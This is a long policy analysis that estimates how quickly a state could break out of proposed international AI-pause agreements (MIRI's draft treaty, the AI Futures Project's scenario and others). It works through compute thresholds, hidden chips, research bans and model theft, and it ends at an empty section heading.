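*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, aims to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, partly by limiting training runs and the speed of data centres. The 20 years are a goal rather than a breakout time, because the plan could meet that goal even if a state were able to break out within months.

A limit on training runs determines what a developer may build, and a limit on computing speed determines how long it would take to build something bigger. If the rules capped runs at 10^25 FLOP and data centres at the speed of 10,000 H100s, a data centre at the speed limit, running at 40% utilisation, would finish the largest permitted run in 29 days. A forbidden capability that required 10^27 FLOP would take 7.9 years, or about half that if efficiency doubled every year and the operator waited before starting.

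Limiting the speed of each data centre protects much better against a company than against a government. A state with 100 such data centres could link them and, if the connections were good enough, complete the forbidden training run in 29 days. To keep a state's breakout time long, a treaty also has to limit the total computing power on the state's territory.

A 20-year goal also requires algorithms to improve very slowly. If efficiency doubled every year, a cap on training runs would have to start about a million times below the computation needed for the forbidden capability, compared with 190 times below if efficiency grew 30% a year. One reader of *A Narrow Path* called this requirement its main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from finding better algorithms.

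The plan partly addresses this by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems. The ban applies only to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand. The plan's defenders say the ban would therefore not affect most software. But another reader pointed out that the definition seems to cover nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, so the ban could still be very costly.

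### Choosing the breakout time first

A September 2026 essay by an advocate of an AI pause proposed reversing the procedure, so that governments would first decide how much breakout time they want and then choose limits on models and chips to provide it. The essay takes the Iran nuclear deal as its precedent and recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. It counts as breakout either AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that can enable attacks with biological weapons.

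The margin is this long because the estimates are uncertain. The author wants at least one year of real warning, because governments and international bodies react slowly, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. Both examples allow for an estimate that is three times too long. A factor of three may not be enough, because the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the length of a takeoff differ by much more than that.

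By the essay's estimates, a freeze at the current frontier would fall short of a three-year margin. The essay puts fully self-improving AI one to two years away at the current pace, and suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But governments cannot recall open-weight models, which the essay estimates are six to eight months behind. Destroying every closed model would therefore add at most six to eight months, leaving self-improvement 18 to 32 months away at the current pace. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the margin.

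This leads to a trade-off between how capable the permitted models are and how many chips are allowed. The author suggests that a pause allowing GPT-6 and a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The limits would also change with events. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority in charge could order the most capable permitted models destroyed. If someone openly released a forbidden model, the authority could reduce the number of chips each organisation may hold.

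The two-to-three-year figure is a design target. The essay has no method for predicting breakout time from a given combination of AI models and chips, and its exchange rate between the two is only an illustration.

Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, halving the chips makes research about 1.7 times slower. By this rough check, the author's example works only if starting from GPT-6 instead of Fable 5.0 makes the remaining research about 1.7 times faster, which nobody has measured.

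The same relationship suggests how strict the chip limits would have to be. If self-improving AI is two years away, stretching that to three years would mean cutting computing power to about 60% of its current level. If it is one year away, computing power would have to fall to about a quarter of its current level. These figures cover all the chips a state could use after breaking out, but the essay proposes a limit for each organisation, so a government that combined several companies' chips could still break out sooner than the target allows.

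## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose moving almost all AI chips into monitored facilities and capping the size of training runs, rather than limiting how many chips each organisation may hold. Their draft would delay superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They calculate that exceeding the main training limit would take from under three hours to 32 years, depending on the number of chips, but they do not estimate how long a state would need to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement.

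### The limits and the reasons for them

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body would run inspections. These are the limits that matter most for breakout:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
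| Chip cluster | More than 16 H100e | Owner must keep it in a monitored facility |

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, so Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold low. The threshold is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. They expect models trained below it with 2025 methods to be safe, and it is low enough to leave some room for those methods to improve.

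Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist would be unlikely to pass that level by accident. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would let the technical body track how capable models of a given size are becoming and lower the limits if necessary. The separate limit on further training addresses the 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, but a treaty could still stop people from improving them substantially.

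The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, since inspectors can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but may struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Three months before the draft was published, Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) put the threshold at 8 H100e. The published draft doubles that but notes that the technical body might have to return to 8.

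### What sixteen chips can do

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100e perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and just under five years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format that doubles the chips' speed. They call these settings realistic but optimistic. Developers have begun to train in 8-bit formats, so Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 10^24 FLOP is the safer one for planning. The table gives their results for other numbers of chips and the date by which authorities should have found clusters of each size.

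| Chips (H100e) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

The deadlines closely follow the training times. If a cluster started a forbidden run on the day the agreement took effect, authorities would be due to find it at about the time it finished. The timetable therefore has almost no slack. (The treaty text itself is stricter and gives states 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit.)

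All these times are for exceeding the training limit, and a state would need much longer to reach the frontier. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips would need 29 years to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, and almost 500 years to complete one of 10^26 FLOP.

One reader of the draft argued on these grounds for a looser limit of about 64 H100s. The reader calculated that this cluster would need around 50 years to train a frontier model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even after methods became ten times better. A member of the MIRI team replied that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. If models become dangerous soon after 10^24 FLOP, 64 chips would reach that amount in about 15 months.

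### Pooling small clusters

These times also assume that each cluster works alone. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, linked with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days, compared with five years for one cluster. A state with 625 such clusters would have 10,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, or longer if the links between sites were slow.

The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so operators may not avoid its size limit by spreading chips across small sites. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original definition was hard to enforce. An operator could keep many sites below the limit and, if inspectors found one, deny that it belonged to a network. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that pooled small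 clusters could exceed 10^24 FLOP at modest cost.

The MIRI team responded by adding a memory limit. A cluster now also counts as large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Secret training at that scale would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could report it. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites and people, so a report would be less likely.

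A state must open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, but two limits weaken this rule. Inspectors may make only 20 such visits a year in each country, and the whole executive council must agree to each one. Since the United States and China are the council's first members, either could veto an inspection on its own territory.

### Hidden chips and open withdrawal

Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many chips a state could hide. Their closest estimate is that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably already been smuggled into China. This is a poor guide to the hidden stock because Chinese authorities could find and declare many of these chips if they chose to. If China hid a tenth of the lower figure, it would have 10,000 H100e, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. A tenth of the higher figure, or 100,000 H100e, could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days.

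Scher worries that both governments might set some chips aside before inspectors arrive and assign top scientists to a secret project. A government with a year's notice of inspections could build a secret data centre before they began. The AI Futures Project has since estimated that about 1.5% of chips could stay hidden.

Open withdrawal would be faster still. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Complying would leave it little hardware for a breakout, so a state set on building superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. If it refused and had 1 million H100e in declared facilities, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

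Against such a state, the draft relies on other members' threat to impose sanctions, sabotage the chips through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Keeping chips in monitored facilities helps because everyone knows where they are. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and the option of keeping key facilities in third countries. The draft includes neither, but it would at least let the executive council cap chip production so that no state could stockpile chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues do not say how high the cap should be.

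The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives one figure for breakout to superintelligence, but for a stricter treaty than the one it proposes. It writes that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure. It shows no calculation, and says elsewhere that the longer breakout time depends on methods not improving. The institute rejects this option because it wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI and is optimistic that strong verification and enforcement would be enough.

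The paper also gives no expected lifetime for the agreement and no probability that it would survive for ten or twenty years. The agreement has no end date, and the paper argues that even a five-year pause might be too short to solve the safety problems. It acknowledges that keeping the agreement in force for as long as necessary "may not be practical", since a secret state project or a country outside the agreement could cause it to collapse.

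### Why the research ban provides most of the delay

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways to train outside monitored facilities and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

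Scher and colleagues say this is necessary because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 within the proposed training limit after one year. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

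The ban is supposed to stop this progress completely, but MIRI does not expect it to. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumes that under the agreement training methods would still improve by 50% a year and chips by 6%, while spending would grow by 3%. At those rates, a training run longer than about two years would be outperformed by a shorter run started later. At today's much faster rates, the limit is about four and a half months.

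The next table applies the same logic to a single cluster of 16 H100e at 40% utilisation. It counts only improvements in methods and assumes the operator waits for the best moment to start.

| Computation the target needs today | No progress in methods | 50% a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP (Kimi K2.5) | 29 years | 8.5 years | 4.1 years |
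| 10^26 FLOP | 495 years | 15.5 years | 6.6 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 50,000 years | 27 years | 11 years |

Slowing progress from a threefold gain each year to a 50% gain adds nine years to the breakout time for a target of 10^26 FLOP. Halving the permitted cluster to 8 chips would add only about eight months at the faster rate and 1.7 years at the slower one, so tighter chip limits cannot make up for a failed research ban.

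The limit on training runs also does not ban the final run in the best plan, which at both rates of progress uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP or less and so is below the banned size. The operator would still break the rules by not reporting the run and by using unapproved techniques, but inspectors would have to find the cluster first.

The technical body could lower the limits as methods improve, and its director could make a reduction that takes effect immediately and lasts 30 days. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, the training limit would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP within about four years to keep pace, compared with about eleven years if efficiency grew by 50% a year.

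### Whether the ban would hold

One person can carry an important idea across a border, and inspectors cannot reverse its spread. The approved list would keep new techniques out of monitored facilities, but a secret project could use anything it learned.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size, which might come with little warning, would shorten the 16-chip cluster's five-year run to about eight months.

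Even the threefold rate may be too low for a state that only wants to match existing models. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match a known capability might fall as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, it could take 16 chips about two years to reach a capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP. A ban should slow this decline considerably, because much of the improvement presumably comes from open research on far more chips than a hidden project would have.

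Inspectors would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, checking where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. The number of people to watch depends on which researchers are considered important. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and is unsure it would work.

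AI systems make the problem worse because, as Scher points out, if they do most of the research, inspectors would have to check what people are using existing models for as well as keep track of human researchers. The August 2025 draft did not treat models at the time as clearly good enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since, and the draft would let people keep running existing ones.

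### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how much longer it would then take to reach superintelligence.

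The draft would lengthen these times by denying chips to countries that do not join. MIRI argues this is feasible because few companies can make the chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the processors, and three companies dominate the specialised memory. If a country were cut off from these suppliers, its existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete.

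However, research in such a country could continue. MIRI accepts that better methods might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but says this would take "many years" for a state with little computing power. It gives no figure, so the table below tests the claim for a state with 1,000 H100e at 40% utilisation.

| Computation the target needs today | No progress in methods | 50% a year | Threefold a year |
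|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 5.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 790 years | 17 years | 7 years |

MIRI's claim is convincing for a target far beyond today's frontier, but less so for the frontier itself if methods keep improving quickly. A state with so few chips probably could not sustain threefold progress alone, because research also needs computing power. It would depend on ideas and people from abroad.

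The draft bars members and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Former AI researchers would get paid positions in safer fields, which would make them more expensive to recruit. MIRI still worries that even a few defectors could disproportionately speed up a project outside the agreement, because so few people can advance frontier AI. A member state could also move secret research to a country that inspectors cannot enter.

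MIRI considers it vital for every country with a very large number of chips to join. Most of these countries depend on trade with the United States or China, which gives the two governments considerable leverage. For countries that refuse, MIRI points to the pressure that other states have put on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. North Korea is a discouraging precedent because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and their draft permits military action against a country developing superintelligence, whether or not it has signed.

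### Costs, lost benefits and smaller states

The most obvious objection is that the world would give up whatever benefits more capable AI could bring. Scher and colleagues accept this, and they also expect losses for industry and investors, the end of the American lead in AI, and some risk that inspections would expose secrets. They reply that people could keep using today's models and that owners would keep their chips, even if they had to move them. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

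The institute's main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. The case for the draft therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could accept all the breakout calculations and still oppose the agreement.

Others object that so much monitoring of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse the monitoring, but think the current race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls as safeguards.

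Smaller states have their own reasons to stay out. MIRI acknowledges that monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies, and that they have less intelligence infrastructure. It wants the major powers to pay for most of the early work and to offer poorer members technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters. Under the draft, members of the executive council would fund the entire regular budget. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and might be unable to sell AI services to members.

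The draft gives smaller states much less say in decisions than the United States and China, which would choose the head of the technical body and could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Their inspectors would also have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever it took place. The council could admit more members, but Scher and colleagues leave that to negotiation. If these terms kept many countries out, a state planning to break out would have more places to hide chips and researchers.

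## The AI Futures Project's 2026 estimate for a secret project on hidden chips

MIRI's draft leaves open how many chips a state could hide and how long it would need to build superintelligence with them. The AI Futures Project estimates both for a similar regime in *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. The group expects a joint search by the United States and China to miss about 1.5% of a country's chips, and it calculates that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to build superintelligence.

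One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese secret project with about 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Readers took this branch to mean that the project would build AI that outperforms top human experts around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The author who replied to them did not dispute those dates. The restrictions take effect in early 2030, so the breakout time is about 14 years.

The estimate is long because its target requires research that nobody has yet done. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100e would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six days and one of 10^28 FLOP in 19 months. The project could match today's frontier almost at once and would spend the rest of the time on that research.

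### What the deal would restrict

In the scenario, the two governments reach their deal in 2029, shortly before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project dates to 2030. Auditors work inside the chip factories and make sure every new chip goes to a monitored facility. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare.

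The deal differs from MIRI's in two ways that affect breakout time. First, it lets companies keep training more capable models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the scenario, the permitted models are about as capable as the most gifted humans by the mid-2030s. The governments then hold the ceiling there while those models work on making superintelligence safe, which is expected to take until about 2040.

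Second, the deal makes all AI research public, so that each side can see what the other is doing. It also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. A secret project could therefore read nearly everything that the legal projects discover.

The estimate also helps determine how long the deal can last. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that the governments should get what they want from the deal before a secret project could succeed. Improving technology also limits how long the deal can last, because once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a suitable computer, and counting chips no longer helps. Astral Codex Ten predicts that this will take a few decades.

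### How many chips could stay hidden

Inspectors would find most chips easily, because they sit in giant data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. They would look for the rest in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods together would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. To hide 1.5%, a state would have to hide everything outside those sites and some of what is inside them, so the figure looks cautious. But the 99% figure covers only where chips are now, and a government that expected inspections might move some of them first.

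The 1.5% is a share of one country's chips, so the size of the hidden stock depends on how many chips that country has. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. If 500,000 is 1.5% of China's chips, China has about 33 million, or one sixth of the total. China's recent share is lower, at about 10%, which would give a hidden stock of 300,000. If one secret project had 1.5% of the world's chips, it would have 3 million.

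The table shows roughly how much these differences matter. It starts from the 14-year figure, changes only the number of hidden chips, and applies Larsen's estimate that cutting computing power to a tenth makes research about six times slower.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Where the number comes from | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.5% of China's chips, if China has a tenth of the world's | 21 years |
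| 500,000 | The scenario | 14 years |
| 660,000 | Median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 11 years |
| 1.6 million | High estimate of the same | 6 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% of the world's chips | 3.5 years |

The smuggling figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. Customer records would be least reliable for smuggled chips, so these chips are an obvious place to look for a hidden stock.

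The smuggled chips probably wouldn't all end up in a secret project. Indictments and investigative reporting already point to nearly 300,000 H100e, so inspectors would have leads. The oldest chips would also be wearing out by 2030. Still, smuggled chips alone could plausibly supply the 500,000 in the scenario, even if the Chinese government diverted none of the chips it had bought or made legally.

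The percentage hidden is also a limited guide to a secret project's size, because the total stock changes. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that would have been only 30,000. In the scenario, 1.5% is 500,000 because the total has grown so much. If a search missed a fixed number of chips, such as those smuggled before 2026, the hidden share would shrink as the stock grew, even though the secret project would be no weaker.

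### From chips to research progress

The AI Futures Project estimates research progress from all the chips a developer uses, whether to run experiments, run AI systems that do research, or train the final models. It assumes that a project with fewer chips cuts all three uses in proportion.

The calculation measures capability by effective computation, a running total of all the training a project has done. Each year's training counts for more if algorithmic efficiency was higher that year. The growth rate is then:

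yearly growth in effective computation = training computation per year × algorithmic efficiency ÷ effective computation so far

If a project loses nine tenths of its chips, this rate immediately falls tenfold. The project keeps the models it already has, so its capability still improves, but more slowly. The rate then partly recovers, because methods keep getting better while the running total grows slowly.

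The speed at which methods improve depends on research effort and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency = research effort ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^*b*

Here *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a value of zero means they get no harder.

Having fewer chips hurts a project twice. It can run fewer experiments, which reduces its research effort. It also needs better methods than a richer project to reach the same capability, so it has to find harder ideas. Combining the two equations gives the slowdown once the rate has settled:

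slowdown = (*a* × *k*^*b*)^(1 ÷ (1 + *b*))

In this formula, *k* is the cut in computing power and *a* is the resulting cut in research effort. Suppose a tenfold cut in chips reduces research effort fourfold. If *b* is 1, progress slows by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. If *b* is 0, the factor is 4, and if *b* is 3, it is about 8. As *b* grows, the factor approaches 10.

The AI Futures Project got the median of six and the 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 by running the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. The median depends only slightly on when the cut happens, and is about five if the cut comes two years before AI can replace a company's human software engineers. The most important input is the current rate of software progress. The second most important is how much research effort depends on chips, which the group estimated by polling AI researchers.

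The calculation treats all AI development as a single continuous training run, which probably makes small projects look faster than they would be. Some advances require a new design and therefore training from scratch, which takes far longer for a project with few chips.

### Why a year of work could take more than ten

One reader of the scenario found the result baffling. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive about a year after the date the restrictions take effect. The reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, particularly when it could read everyone else's research.

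An author replied that progress depends heavily on computing power and that the project would have very little of it. The project would have about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide, roughly half of which goes to AI research and development.

Comparing the secret project with the whole world exaggerates the gap, because no single company would have 100 million H100e for research. If the United States kept its recent share of about 72% of the world's compute, and its largest developer had a fifth to a quarter of that, as Berg and Ho's figures imply, the developer would have 14 to 18 million H100e, roughly 30 times as much as the secret project. If research slows sixfold for each tenfold cut in compute, the secret project would need 14 to 16 years to do one year of that developer's work, which is close to the date in the scenario.

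The next table shows how the estimate changes with the two inputs. Each entry is the time the secret project would need to do work that takes the leading company one year.

| Leading company's research chips (H100e) | Multiple of secret project's stock | 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10 | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 15 million | 30 | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
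| 25 million | 50 | 8 years | 21 years | 34 years |
| 100 million | 200 | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |

A project facing a company with 15 million chips would need about six years at the low end of the group's interval. "More than a decade" is therefore a central estimate, and a government that wants to be safe if the assumptions prove unfavourable should plan for a shorter time.

The table also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. The year of remaining work is based on the leading company continuing to add chips. With a fixed stock, both that company and the secret project would need longer. Help from public research would shorten the secret project's time.

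It also extends the sixfold rule well beyond the tenfold cut the AI Futures Project calculated it for. The rule assumes that research effort responds to chips the same way over the whole range. A member of the group acknowledged that this might not hold even for a tenfold cut made today, when human researchers still do much of the work.

The estimate also depends on how much work is left when the restrictions begin. A reader used the group's framework to model an attack that destroyed 90% of the leading laboratory's present and future computing power and also damaged the chip supply chain. An early attack delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but one just before the final training run finished delayed it by only six months. If the deal in *AI 2040* took effect six months later, a secret project would start with about half as much work to do.

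### How much public research would help

The author who defended the estimate agreed that published methods could help a secret project. The plan is meant to limit this by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot copy, and by slowing the improvement of algorithms. Companies also have less reason to look for better algorithms if they have to publish them.

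Anyone can copy a new network design from a paper, but large collections of training tasks and software written for one kind of chip are much harder to pass on.

The experience of Chinese companies so far supports the sceptical reader. Z.ai has stayed within months of the frontier, partly by using others' discoveries, and a secret project under this deal could read about even more of them. If having few chips simply made all research several times slower, Z.ai should have fallen steadily further behind Anthropic.

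But copying can only bring the secret project up to the permitted frontier, and its goal is to go beyond it. Reading about the permitted models also would not help much if they are better mainly because companies trained them on far more chips.

The rate of progress in public methods is therefore crucial. Suppose the leading company has 15 million H100e when the restrictions begin and the secret project has 500,000. At some point methods would improve so much that the smaller stock could train anything the larger one could have trained in 2030:

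| Yearly improvement in methods the project can use | Time until 500,000 chips match 15 million |
|---|---|
| 12% | 30 years |
| 30% | 13 years |
| 50% | 8.4 years |
| Threefold | 3.1 years |

The secret project would then still have to do the research that the leading company had left to do in 2030, unless someone had published that as well. Even so, a breakout time of 14 years is hard to defend if usable methods improve by much more than 30% a year. Rahman assumes 50% a year under MIRI's agreement, which bans much of the research that would be published under *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project's estimate depends on incentives and regulation slowing algorithmic progress more than MIRI's ban would.

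In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, referring to small research laboratories. If that meant a small project could use only a tenth of today's progress, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12%, as in the first row of the table. A project with 500,000 H100e could train models larger than any of today's, so most methods that work at today's scale should work for it too. For such a project, the argument applies only to methods that need the much larger training runs of the 2030s.

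A single discovery could also make the estimate wrong. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how often companies find ways to get more from the same computation. He says gains of about 1.2 times are frequent, gains of about two times come sometimes, and gains of about ten times come "every once in a while". If a company published a tenfold gain that applied to all of the secret project's work, it would help roughly as much as having ten times the chips. By the sixfold rule, 14 years of work would then take a little over two.

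One participant in the discussion thought researchers would probably find something more extreme, an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could produce superhuman AI. This participant wanted governments to punish researchers for spreading new ideas, and cited American secrecy rules for radar and nuclear weapons as precedents. They believed most AI breakthroughs have spread because researchers shared them freely, so stopping publication would slow the whole field.

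Others replied that restrictions on publishing might do little against secret government projects. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm even if the public did not, and either could use it in secret. The restrictions would lengthen a state's breakout time only if they delayed the discovery itself. They would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI systems are safe. One of the scenario's authors was still open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit the drawbacks.

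### If chips matter less than the model assumes

There is also a more basic disagreement about how far research depends on computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that once AI can do all the work of developing AI, it might produce dramatically better systems within months, even with the same number of chips. Better algorithms would make the AI researchers more productive, so they would find further improvements faster, even as these became harder to find.

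Forethought, a research organisation, identifies two main obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and training each new generation of models could take months. It considers both serious but thinks developers could plausibly work around them, for example because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need.

This argument does not show that 500,000 chips would be enough, because "the same number of chips" could still be a large number. Under the sixfold rule, a step that might take a company with 15 million chips six months would take the secret project seven years. But if Forethought is right that ideas get harder to find only slowly, *b* is low and the rule is too pessimistic about small projects.

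With *b* at zero, the slowdown depends only on how much research effort falls. An earlier estimate, informed by interviews and surveys, was that ten times more computing power for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times. At that rate, a project with one thirtieth of the chips would take about four years to do a year's work. The AI Futures Project expects research to depend much more heavily on chips once AI does most of the thinking, because there will be plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them. This is plausible, but nobody has observed research at that stage.

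The estimate depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. If chips limit research as much as the AI Futures Project thinks, a secret project with one thirtieth of the chips could need more than ten years to do what would otherwise take one. If chips matter less, the same work would take about four years, and public research would shorten that further.

### A stolen or copied model

The secret project in the scenario has to develop its own AI, even though far better models become available to everyone in the 2030s. The same reader asked why the project would not start from those models. In the scenario, the best permitted models match the best humans in the mid-2030s, about eight years before the secret project reaches that level on its own.

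A secret project that stole one of those models would skip most of the work. In the readers' interpretation of the branch, the project needs only about a year to go from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence. A project that stole a comparable model in 2035 might need longer, because it would not yet have the more efficient methods it would have developed by 2043, but it could still finish well before 2044.

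The plan relies on security to prevent model theft. Astral Codex Ten says the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's parameters over them would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices. In the scenario, the governments quickly become confident in these precautions and let companies resume training larger models in January 2030. Larsen notes that the governments could extend the pause if they were not confident, but that the plan depends on them eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible.

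A secret project could also use distillation, which requires only access to a model's answers. The plan calls for monitoring how people use advanced models and having the models refuse some high-risk requests. Larsen says more research is needed on better ways to limit what a project could gain from distillation. Distillation may be harder to prevent than theft, because the plan is for people everywhere to use these models.

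### The chance that a secret project succeeds

To succeed, a secret project would have to stay undetected and work fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in its scenario and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

That figure does not give the chance of detection. A project would have a 9% chance of success if it had a 70% chance of being detected and, independently, a 30% chance of being fast enough. It would have the same chance of success if it were certain to be fast enough but had a 91% chance of being detected. The first case would give much less reason to trust the inspectors.

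Whether a secret project is fast enough depends on the timetable for legal AI development. In the scenario, the governments entrust their nuclear weapons and other vital systems to safe AI in about 2040, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. A secret project that finished in 2044 would be four years too late, but it would finish first if the safety research took five years longer than planned. It would also finish first if it had 1.6 million H100e instead of 500,000, because under the sixfold rule it would then be done in about 2036.

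One author thinks that the other side would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e using existing kinds of evidence, but is less sure of this than of detection with future technology. In the scenario, lie detectors and ways to check AI work without exposing secrets make everyone very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. By the server figures that Berg and Ho used, 500,000 actual H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, one eighth of New York City's average consumption. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same computing power.

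Another reader objected that China might run a secret project even if it expected the project to fail. Joining the deal would slow American companies, which could benefit China whatever the project achieved. This is a good reason to expect attempts, but it does not make any attempt more likely to succeed. It means the deal cannot rely on a low chance of success to discourage cheating and would need a penalty for being caught.

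Larsen calls the work on secret projects the group's current best guess. Many of the authors had different intuitions while writing it, and they remain substantially uncertain. Larsen also thinks further research could improve the analysis considerably, and asks whether governments could soon take steps that would make secret projects much less viable.

### When the legal chips are gone

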